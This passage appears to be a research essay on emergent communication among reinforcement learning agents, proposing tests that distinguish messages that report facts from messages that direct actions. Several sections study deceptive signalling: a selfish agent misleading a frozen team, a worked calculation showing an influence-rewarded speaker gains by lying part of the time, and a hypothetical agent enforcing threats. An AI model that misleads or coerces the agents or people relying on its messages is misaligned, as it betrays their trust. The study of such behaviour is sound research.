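A listener also can stop following messages that have become harmful only if it keeps learning. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) tested what happens when listeners can't keep learning. They trained a cooperative team whose members shared encoded observations, then froze the team's policies and replaced one member with an agent trained to maximize only its own reward.

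There were three tasks. In the first, six agents had to visit every free square of a map and earned reward for each square that nobody had visited yet. The second was the same, but only the right half of the map counted. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without occupying the same square. The table shows the average reward of the cooperative agents:

| Task | Original team | Selfish agent joins, cannot send | Selfish agent joins, can send | Team learns again |
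|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Right half | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Own goals | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

The selfish agent's messages had a large influence on the listeners, lowering each one's score by about 13 points in the first two tasks and 19 in the third. The selfish agent earned 103.7 on the whole map when it could send messages and 45.5 when it could not. To interpret the messages, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct what a cooperative agent had seen, using only what that agent sent. When they applied the network to the selfish agent's messages, it produced false pictures of that agent's surroundings.

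The last column supports premise 3 for listeners that can adapt. Once the team resumed learning, it recovered most of its losses, and the selfish agent's reward on the whole map fell to 32.9. But the selfish agent had apparently stopped learning by then, since Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides at the same time to future work. An agent that kept learning might have found new ways to mislead the team.

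### How much a speaker can lie

Jaques and colleagues also argue that a speaker gains nothing by lying when agents meet repeatedly, because it would lose its influence, though they allow that this may not hold for one-time encounters. But a small calculation shows that a speaker can lie quite often without losing its influence on the listener.

Suppose the treasure is on the right in 30 percent of rounds and on the left in the rest. The listener sees only the message and learns the best response to it. The speaker always sends A when the treasure is on the right. When it is on the left, the speaker should send B but sometimes sends A instead. The listener will still go right after A as long as the treasure is there in more than half of the rounds in which A is sent. This holds if the speaker sends A in fewer than 3/7 of the left-hand rounds.

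| How often the speaker sends A when the treasure is on the left | Rounds with A | Influence (bits) | Information about the treasure (bits) | Listener's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 100% |
| 2/7 of the time | 50% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 80% |
| 2/5 of the time | 58% | 0.98 | 0.30 | 72% |
| Always | 100% | 0 | 0 | 70% |

The honest speaker has less influence than either of the two speakers that sometimes lie. A speaker rewarded only for influence would do best to lie in two of every seven left-hand rounds, even though its reward doesn't favor either move by the listener. Influence is highest when the listener's moves are hardest to predict without the message, and lying at this rate makes the two moves equally common.

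In this example, any speaker with influence also raises the listener's success above the 70 percent it could get by always going left, so influence does show that the message is informative. But greater influence does not mean that the message is more informative, and the influence reward increases with the amount of influence.

A speaker that wants the listener to go right every time would lie even more often, in nearly 3/7 of the left-hand rounds. The listener would gain almost nothing from the messages but would go right in close to 60 percent of rounds. Crawford and Sobel's 1982 theory of strategic communication implies that agents communicate less as their interests diverge. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains that senders may then choose messages that benefit only themselves, which gives receivers less reason to pay attention.

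Early experiments with learning agents were consistent with this. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) found that self-interested agents could negotiate through a channel whose messages had a fixed meaning in the game, but only agents whose objective included each other's rewards could make effective use of cheap talk. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) showed that, in a modified sender-receiver game, standard learning algorithms could produce communication between agents whose interests partly conflicted. The agents communicated more when their interests overlapped more. The paper also distinguishes communication from manipulation, which a measure of influence alone cannot do. In the table above, for example, the speaker that lies two times in five has more influence than the honest one.

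*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards speakers for moving listeners' beliefs toward the truth, which avoids rewarding deception. Its language models play a game in which crewmates discuss who among them is a hidden imposter. A speaker's reward depends on how its message changes the other crewmates' beliefs about the true imposter, so the training program must have access to the imposter's identity. Because the reward is based only on listeners' beliefs, a speaker could earn it either by describing evidence or by telling the others whom to accuse.

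### Help that is not a report

Premise 4 assumes that a helpful message helps by informing. The random symbol that got two guards to the same gate helped them without carrying any information about the world. The messages in Cleanup and Harvest seem to have been mostly about the speakers' own behavior. Agents rewarded for influence had higher speaker consistency, and Jaques and colleagues concluded that these agents announce what they are doing and gain influence when that information matters to a listener.

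Suppose an agent in Cleanup always sends the same symbol while cleaning the river, and another agent responds by going to the apples. The symbol could mean "I am cleaning", "there will soon be apples" or "go and collect apples". The second agent gets the same apples under all three translations, so neither its higher reward nor the speaker's influence is evidence for one over the others.

An agent could also use the beam to back up threats. It could learn to send a certain symbol and then fire at any agent that does not start cleaning. By obeying, the listener would give up some apples but avoid losing 50 points, so it would benefit from responding, as premise 3 requires. The message would also carry useful information about what the speaker will do next. Yet the listener would be better off if the speaker had never started making threats. There is no evidence that the agents did this, but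 a correlation between being influenced and earning more would not rule it out, because agents that obeyed would avoid the penalties that others received.

### Fifty runs without influence

Eccles and colleagues also tried the influence reward on their digit-sum task, where it failed in all 50 runs. Their own training terms, which encourage the speaker to signal and the listener to respond, each succeeded in most runs.

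At the start of training, the listener gains nothing by responding to random symbols, and the speaker gains nothing by choosing symbols carefully while the listener ignores them. Eccles and colleagues point out that even if the speaker becomes slightly informative, the listener may still have no reason to respond, because the listener's best action can be the same whatever it hears.

Their signaling term gives the speaker a reason to become informative before anyone listens. In the notation used earlier, training minimizes

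−λH(m) + (H(m|x) − H_target)²,

where x is the speaker's trajectory and λ is a weight. The first part encourages the speaker to use all its symbols about equally often overall. The second keeps its uncertainty in any particular situation close to a target, usually about half the maximum. Pushing that uncertainty to zero would give the highest mutual information, but Eccles and colleagues found that maximizing mutual information directly led to poor solutions. They suspect that speakers get stuck in whatever code they find first. To switch from always sending A in some situation to always sending B, a speaker that changes gradually has to pass through a stage where it sends each half the time, and a strong penalty on uncertainty blocks the way.

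To see how the terms helped, they calculated what each agent could gain from the channel at different points in training. For the listener, this was the reward of the best possible listener for the current speaker, minus the reward of the best listener without a channel. For the speaker, it was the reward of the best possible speaker for the current listener, minus that of a speaker sending random symbols. Both gains stayed low without the terms. Encouraging the listener to respond raised the speaker's potential gain first and then the listener's, while encouraging the speaker to signal raised them in the opposite order.

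Jaques and colleagues rely on a link between a message's influence on the listener and its informativeness. That link no longer holds when training includes the listening term, which rewards responses to messages whether or not they help. Early in training, messages can therefore have influence without being informative.

Eccles and colleagues think the influence reward failed because, for a given listener, the most influential way of sending messages "has no relation to the speaker's input". Suppose a listener chooses between two sums, picking the first 90 percent of the time after message A and the second 90 percent of the time after message B. The speaker has the most influence, 0.53 bits, when it sends each message half the time. It could do that by sending A for even digits and B for odd ones, or by choosing at random. Both methods earn the same influence reward, so the reward doesn't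 encourage the speaker to base its messages on its digit.

This is a good objection to using influence as a training signal, but the failed runs do not refute the argument that influence shows a message is informative. That argument applies only to messages that influence a listener, and the speakers here seem to have gained no influence. The diagnosis does show how much depends on the listener, because the influence reward can make messages informative only if the listener stops responding to uninformative ones.

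It is less clear why the same reward seemed to work in Cleanup. Part of the reason may be that the speaker's actions and messages shared a network, so its messages may have revealed its actions from early on, as in the matrix games, and given listeners something useful to respond to. The speaker in the digit task takes no other actions, so its network is trained only to send messages. But a shared network cannot be the whole explanation, because the influence reward also brought no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt, where the finder's actions and messages shared one.

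### Describing the world and changing behavior

CORAL offers a more direct comparison between a speaker that only describes and one that also learns to influence. Its information agent learns to send messages from which, together with the control agent's action, a network can predict the next observation, the next reward and whether the episode will end. A second training term makes each message help predict the next one. A third rewards influence, but multiplies it by an estimate of how much the control agent benefits:

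U = max(0, ½ΔV + ½A).

Here ΔV is how much the message raises the control agent's forecast of its reward, compared with a message of zeros, and A is how much better the agent's action turned out than expected. Both are rescaled to count about equally. If the combined estimate is negative, the message's influence is not rewarded.

Martinez and colleagues trained the information agent on seven kinds of grid task, froze it, and paired it with new control agents on six tasks that neither had seen, including larger maps with locked doors, lava or moving obstacles. They then repeated the experiment with an information agent trained without the influence term. Control agents paired with this "passive" information agent needed almost twice as many steps to match the full system, and earned lower final rewards in two of the less predictable tasks.

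An accurate description is therefore not always the most useful message. Martinez and colleagues suggest that the influence term discourages the information agent from encoding map features that never change and are easy to memorize. However, this effect may come more from the estimate of benefit than from influence, since the random messages had a lot of influence but helped little. Rewarding an information agent for influence without that estimate would help to separate the two.

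Learning to influence may simply have taught the information agent which facts are worth mentioning, so this training difference doesn't establish that its messages are directives and the passive agent's are reports. "There is lava ahead" would change the control agent's next move and earn the influence reward just as "turn left" would, while "the outer walls are gray" would earn nothing.

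## Tests that can separate reports from directives

In 2019, Lowe and colleagues called for measures that could evaluate both messages that share an observation and messages that prompt an action, but they did not propose any. Their advice to intervene on both the environment and the message doesn't help in the treasure example, because moving the treasure changes the letter whether the letter is a report or a directive. A useful test needs a setting in which the same fact can require different actions.

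In one small test, a speaker sees whether some apples are to the east or the west. The speaker and the listener both see a card that gives the listener's job. If the card reads "fetch", the listener should go to the apples. If it reads "clear", the listener should go to the other side and clear the path there. Both agents earn 1 if the listener goes to the correct side and 0 otherwise. All four combinations of side and job are equally likely.

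Two different pairs of agents can earn the full reward in every round. In the reporting pair, the speaker sends A when the apples are in the east and B when they are in the west, whatever is on the card. The listener checks the card to work out where to go. In the directing pair, the speaker checks the card and sends A if the listener should go east and B if it should go west. The listener goes that way without looking at the card.

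### Giving the listener information of its own

To test the listener, a researcher sends it random messages, each equally often, while its own observation o (the card, in the example) varies as usual. The researcher computes I(m; a|o), which is CIC with equal message weights, and I(m; a), which is IC for the same messages. IC misses responses that depend on context, and the gap, I(m; a|o) − I(m; a), measures how much it misses.

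The gap should be positive for a listener that treats messages as reports, because its response to a fact depends on its other information, and zero for a listener that treats them as directives.

The size of the gap follows from the chain rule for mutual information. The information that m carries about a and o together can be added up in two orders:

I(m; a, o) = I(m; o) + I(m; a|o)

I(m; a, o) = I(m; a) + I(m; o|a).

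Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

I(m; a|o) − I(m; a) = I(m; o|a) − I(m; o).

Random assignment makes the message independent of the observation, so I(m; o) is zero and

gap = I(m; o|a).

This is how much the message reveals about what the listener saw, once we know what the listener did. If the listener in the reporting pair hears "apples in the east" and goes west, the card must have read "clear".

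Its four possible rounds are equally common:

| Message | Card | Listener goes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fetch | East |
| A | Clear | West |
| B | Fetch | West |
| B | Clear | East |

When the card is fixed, the message determines the act, so I(m; a|o) is 1 bit. When the card is ignored, messages A and B each go with east once and west once, so I(m; a) is 0 and the gap is 1 bit. The other side of the equation is also 1 bit. In the two rounds where the listener went east, the message is enough to tell what was on the card.

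The listener in the directing pair goes east after A and west after B with either card, so both quantities are 1 bit and the gap is 0. A listener that ignores all messages also has a gap of 0, so the test applies only if CIC is positive.

The messages have to be random. When the listener watched the coin and ignored a speaker who was also watching it, IC was 1 bit and the conditional value was 0, so the gap would be −1. The listener's information, o, also has to vary enough, because the gap can't exceed the uncertainty about o. If the card reads "fetch" 99 times in 100, even a listener that always checks it has a gap of only 0.08 bits.

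In the scout game, where only the listener can see its basket, the gap agrees with Chen's proposed labels. It is 0 bits if the researcher draws only from the two "emergency" messages and 1 bit if only from the two "find" messages. Over all four messages, it is 0.5 bits. A researcher who doesn't know beforehand which messages belong together would see only this average.

The test fails on a fire alarm, which reports a fire but has a gap of 0 because everyone leaves when it rings. The gap stays at 0 even if people use their own information to escape. Suppose a listener can see which of two doors is open, leaves through it if the alarm rings, and otherwise stays put. The alarm carries 1 bit about the act whether or not the researcher knows which door is open, because leaving by either door shows that the alarm rang. The researcher could also measure how much the act depends on the open door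 once the message is known. This is 0.5 bits here and 0 for a listener that only obeys. But the order "leave the building" would also score 0.5 bits, because the listener still chooses the door.

The test makes the opposite error with a conditional command, which it classifies as a report. "If your card reads 'fetch', go east, and if it reads 'clear', go west" is an order, but a listener that follows it behaves exactly like the listener in the reporting pair, so its gap is also 1 bit.

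The agents in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* show how close a conditional command can come to a report. Each agent has a state from 0 to 2 and a context from 0 to 5, and cannot see its partner's. The right act toward the partner is

(partner's state + own context + step number) mod 3,

the remainder after dividing the sum by 3. The sender can't know which act is right, because it doesn't know the receiver's context. If a receiver learned its partner's state from a symbol and always acted correctly, the symbol would carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, about its act once its context was known, and nothing when contexts were pooled. The study reports accuracy instead of this gap, but receivers that choose the right act 91 percent of the time must be combining the two kinds of information.

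This rules out simple orders such as "perform act 2", but not a list of orders such as "in context 0 perform act 2, in context 1 perform act 0". A list that covers six contexts wouldn't help in a seventh, where a report could still be useful to an agent that knew how to act there. The study tested three contexts that the agents had never met in training. Accuracy on the act that depends on the partner was 0.329 with messages and 0.333 without, which is chance. But accuracy on the act that depends only on the agent's own state also fell to chance. The network had never received those inputs and could not act on them, so we can't infer anything about the messages from this result.

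A command with a clause for every possible context would behave like a report in any such test. It is unclear what would then distinguish the two.

### Changing what the speaker sees and what it wants

A fire alarm rings because of smoke, regardless of what the building manager wants people to do, but the manager's orders depend on what the manager wants. This suggests also testing the speaker, first by changing its observation while keeping its goal fixed, then by changing its goal while keeping its observation fixed.

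In the example, the speaker's observation x is the side the apples are on, and its goal g is the job on its card. The table shows how much the message depends on each when the other is held fixed, in bits:

| What the speaker names | I(m; x\|g) | I(m; g\|x) |
|---|---|---|
| The side the apples are on | 1 | 0 |
| The side the listener should go to | 1 | 1 |
| The job on the card | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the reporting speaker and the second is the directing one. Both speakers' messages depend on the observation, but only the directing speaker's depend on the goal. The goal should be held fixed when measuring the first column, because the directing speaker's messages carry 0 bits about the apples when pooled over both cards, even though it looks at the apples in every round.

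In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) trained agents that move around a flat space with colored landmarks. Each agent has a private goal with three parts: an action (go to a place, look at it or do nothing), a location, and the agent that should perform the action. For example, a red agent might want the blue agent to go to the green landmark. Every agent can see the landmarks, but only the red agent knows its goal. All the agents share the reward for meeting everyone's goals.

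The agents could send one of 20 symbols at each step. They developed separate symbols for the actions, the landmark colors and, in larger groups, the agents. Communication raised their reward on new trials from −0.920 to −0.392. They usually sent the symbol for "go to" first, and the listener moved toward the middle of all the landmarks while it waited for the color. An agent did not need to send anything when it had to carry out the goal itself.

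Mordatch and Abbeel label the symbols in this language as commands, "GOTO" and "LOOKAT", but they chose the labels for readability and did not use them in training. The messages depend on the speaker's goal, as the test predicts for directives. But a goal is also a fact about the speaker, so a report such as "I want the blue agent at the green landmark" would depend on it just as much. Because the agents share their reward, a listener that learns what another agent wants has the same reason to act as one that receives an order.

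The training method makes the second reading more plausible. In their more complex settings, Mordatch and Abbeel added a reward for predicting the other agents' goals from their messages:

r = −Σ ‖ĝ − g‖²,

where g is an agent's real goal, ĝ is another agent's prediction of it, and the sum runs over all pairs of agents. The listener doesn't use ĝ when it chooses its actions. This part of the training therefore rewards speakers for making their goals clear, whether or not anyone acts on them.

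Mordatch and Abbeel also had two agents ask a third to go to different landmarks, which had never happened in training. The third agent went to a point between the landmarks. This is an odd way to carry out two orders, since it satisfies neither, but it might be a sensible compromise between two reported wishes. There could also be a simpler explanation. The network combines the messages from all the other agents into a single set of numbers before it chooses an action, so the two requests may just blend.

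A speaker's goal can also determine which facts are worth reporting. Suppose a speaker says where the apples are when the job is to fetch them, and where the path is blocked when the job is to clear it. Its messages depend on the job, even though every one is a report. The influence term in CORAL's training may have taught its information agent to do something similar.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* varies what the sender knows. The researchers replaced the sender's state with another value, kept everything else the same and checked whether its most common message changed. They set thresholds for this and related tests:

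| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Share of situations in which changing the sender's own state changes its message | 0.9 |
| Information about the sender's context once its state is known | Below 0.01 bits |
| Information about the sender's state, divided by information about its partner's state | Above 100 |

In the three unfamiliar contexts, messages were still mainly about the sender. They carried 0.144 units of information about the sender's state and 0.004 about the partner's. The ratio is only 36, but it is unreliable because the second figure is so small, with a spread of ±0.005.

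In another version of the task, the sender's state sometimes changed partway through an episode. On a channel without errors, a change raised the probability that the sender would speak at the next step by 0.523. Within two steps, the receiver's actions had shifted toward the new state in all five training runs. The researchers also replaced the sender's update with either silence or the symbol the sender had intended before the change. The receiver's accuracy was 0.387 higher with the real update than with silence, and 0.137 higher than with the earlier symbol.

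This experiment closely follows the 2019 advice, since the researchers changed the fact and observed the message, then changed the message and observed the act. It shows that the message depends on the sender's state. But the agents always had the same goal, that both act correctly, so the experiment cannot show whether the message would also change if the sender wanted something else.

### Changing the listener's payoffs or the listener

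Suppose the job in the apple example changes from "fetch" to "clear", but only one of the agents sees the new card. These are the success rates if neither agent learns anything new:

| Who sees the new card | Reporting pair | Directing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Only the listener | 100% | 0% |
| Only the speaker | 0% | 100% |

This resembles swapping the paths to the treasure, but it has the practical advantage that neither agent receives an unfamiliar input. Both agents saw both cards in training, and only the mismatch between their cards is new.

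If the listener's payoffs change and the speaker knows it, a speaker that gives directives should change its messages, while one that only reports should not. If only the listener knows about the change, old reports should remain useful, but old directives should help only if the new payoffs happen to favor the same acts.

The difference grows if the listener has to use one message for several jobs. Suppose the apples stay where they are while the listener does five jobs in a row, with a new card each time. It can do all five correctly after one report. If it instead gets one order and keeps following it, it does the first job correctly and, on average, two of the other four, for an average total of three.

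*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) finds a similar pattern in a mathematical model in which a speaker uses language to teach an agent to act on the speaker's behalf. Instructions are the best choice when the agent has little autonomy, and descriptions are best when it has a lot. The model also includes a listener that infers from what the speaker says both what the speaker wants and how much autonomy the speaker has in mind. But this listener already knows what the words mean and which of them are instructions, and researchers studying learned symbols are trying to find out both.

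Replacing the listener is harder than changing its payoffs, because a new listener may not know the code. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, messages raised the average accuracy of the two acts by 0.288 for agents that had trained together, but by only about 0.04 in the mismatched pairings used as controls. Across 90 combinations of sender and receiver, how well the codes happened to match at the first step had a correlation of 0.71 with how much messages helped. Kondylidis and colleagues also found that newcomers had trouble with pairs that used mismatched codes. A listener that doesn't know the code can use neither reports nor directives, so failure with a new listener is not evidence that the messages are directives.

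The researcher should therefore freeze the speaker and let the new listener learn the code under its new payoffs. Suppose the new listener must go to the apples in every round, whatever job is on the speaker's card. It can learn to succeed every time with the reporting speaker. If it can't see the card, however, it can do no better than chance with the directing speaker, because without the card the messages carry no information about where the apples are.

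If the new listener can see the card, however, the directing speaker's messages are as useful as reports. "Go east" means that the apples are in the east if the speaker's job is "fetch", and that they are in the west if its job is "clear". A new listener could learn to work out the apples' location from the message and the job, and would succeed every time. Old directives therefore remain useful to a listener that knows the speaker's goal. Conversely, an accurate report about apples is useless to a listener whose new payoffs depend on the weather.

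The new payoffs also shouldn't set the agents against each other. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* points out that listeners can't verify cheap talk, so agents can lie. If telling the truth would lower the speaker's payoff under the new scheme, even a speaker that had only ever sent reports might change its messages.

Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris (2025), in *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing*, changed payoffs in this way and observed the effect on the signals. Five agents first learned to respond to pictures of handwritten digits with a different act for each digit. Some then began to draw. A sender knew which act the round called for and drew two curves, and a receiver responded to the drawing with the network it used for real digits.

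In one condition, when a sender tricked a receiver into acting, the sender earned reward and the receiver lost reward. The drawings became convincing copies of the digits. When the agents began to cooperate after 300 rounds of training under those payoffs, the copies gradually turned into abstract marks. The predictions of a separate classifier, trained only on real digits, became much less certain on average over ten runs.

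The messages' appearance changed along with the payoffs, but this doesn't show that the messages were directives. A given mark was still a way of getting one particular act, and a speaker that only reported which digit it had in mind could have simplified its drawings too. Spiegel and colleagues also reduced the share of agents that saw real digits during the cooperative phase, so the drawings had less need to resemble digits, and they penalized senders for large or curved drawings. A researcher who uses this test should compare what the messages depend on before and after the change, since a new form may carry the same content. Here, that comparison wouldn't have settled whether the messages were reports or directives, because each digit called for exactly one act.

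### Replacing one fact

The last test changes one fact in a message, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the listener's answer changes accordingly. If the fact is part of a report, the listener should reach the conclusion that the new fact supports, given what else it knows.

Gazzaev and colleagues ran such a test on their text-revising diffusion models. In one task, two agents each held part of a chain of two to four facts, and the receiver had to name the last item in the chain. They built 1,000 pairs of problems in which the receiver's part was identical but one of the sender's facts differed, so the correct answers differed too. A small model was right 8.6 percent of the time without a message and 72.9 percent of the time with the sender's real message.

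Replacing the sender's fact with a false one changed the receiver's answer in 89.4 percent of cases. In 72.9 percent of cases, the receiver gave the answer that the false fact implied, and in 16.5 percent it switched to some other answer. Its accuracy with real messages was also 72.9 percent, so it followed the false fact as reliably as the true one.

A larger model did a task that required each agent to send the other a message. Agent 0 knew which of ten slots it needed but not what was in them. Agent 1 had a table of codes for all ten slots but didn't know which one agent 0 needed. Agent 0 therefore had to send a request before agent 1 could send the code. When Gazzaev and colleagues changed an entry in the table, agent 0 gave the new code every time.

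These results show that a specific fact affected the receiver's answer, but not that the sender reported the fact. Gazzaev and colleagues changed the fact in the sender's input and let the sender produce a new message, so anything the sender had worked out from the fact would have changed too. A sender that told the receiver which answer to give would therefore pass the test if it had enough information to work out the answer. In the exchange with the table, agent 0's request could likewise mean "the slot is number 4" or "send me the code for slot 4", and replacing 4 with 7 should change agent 1's reply under either reading.

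The test is more informative if the listener has several decisions to make. Suppose the listener in the apple example also has to leave a crate next to the apples, whatever its job is. If a message means "the apples are in the east", replacing "east" with "west" should change both where the listener goes and where it leaves the crate. If the message means "go east", the replacement should change only where it goes. An editor could make the same comparison with messages in ordinary language by changing one sentence.

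Even this version of the test can misclassify a message. "Take an umbrella" is an order, but a listener who infers from it that it will rain may also close the windows. A listener that has learned only one use for a report will change only one decision when the report changes. The test can separate reports from orders only if the listener had a reason in training to use the fact in more than one way, and had no other way to learn it.

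### Which tests researchers have run

Each test resembles a published experiment, but only fact replacement has been run in a form close to the one described here, and the others are proposals.

| Test | Closest experiment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between CIC and IC | *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* gives receivers private information | Both measures, computed with random messages |
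| Separate changes to observation and goal | Mordatch and Abbeel vary goals, and the 2026 study varies the sender's state | Both changes for the same speaker |
| New payoffs or a new listener | Spiegel and colleagues change payoffs | A check on whether old messages remain useful |
| Fact replacement | Gazzaev and colleagues change the sender's facts | Several decisions that depend on one fact |

The agents also differ in how they acquired their messages. Gazzaev and colleagues trained their channel with supervision to preserve particular facts, such as the requested slot and the returned code, and they don't claim that a language emerged. The success with fact replacement may not carry over to symbols that agents develop from reward alone.

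No study seems to have used tests like these to sort trained agents' messages into reports and directives. Chen's simulations come fairly close, but Chen assigns the labels by interpreting the game. The 2026 study uses explicit thresholds to decide whether a symbol is about its sender, but a symbol could meet all of them and still be a conditional command.

Before relying on such a classification, researchers should try the tests on agents whose messages are already understood, much as Lowe and colleagues tried SC on agents whose messages never arrived. They could use the apple example. If only the listener sees the card during training, the most helpful thing the speaker can do is indicate where the apples are. If only the speaker sees it and there are just two symbols, the speaker has to indicate where the listener should go. A researcher could train many pairs under each condition and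 check that the tests tell them apart, then apply the tests to pairs in which both agents saw the card and could have settled on either kind of message.
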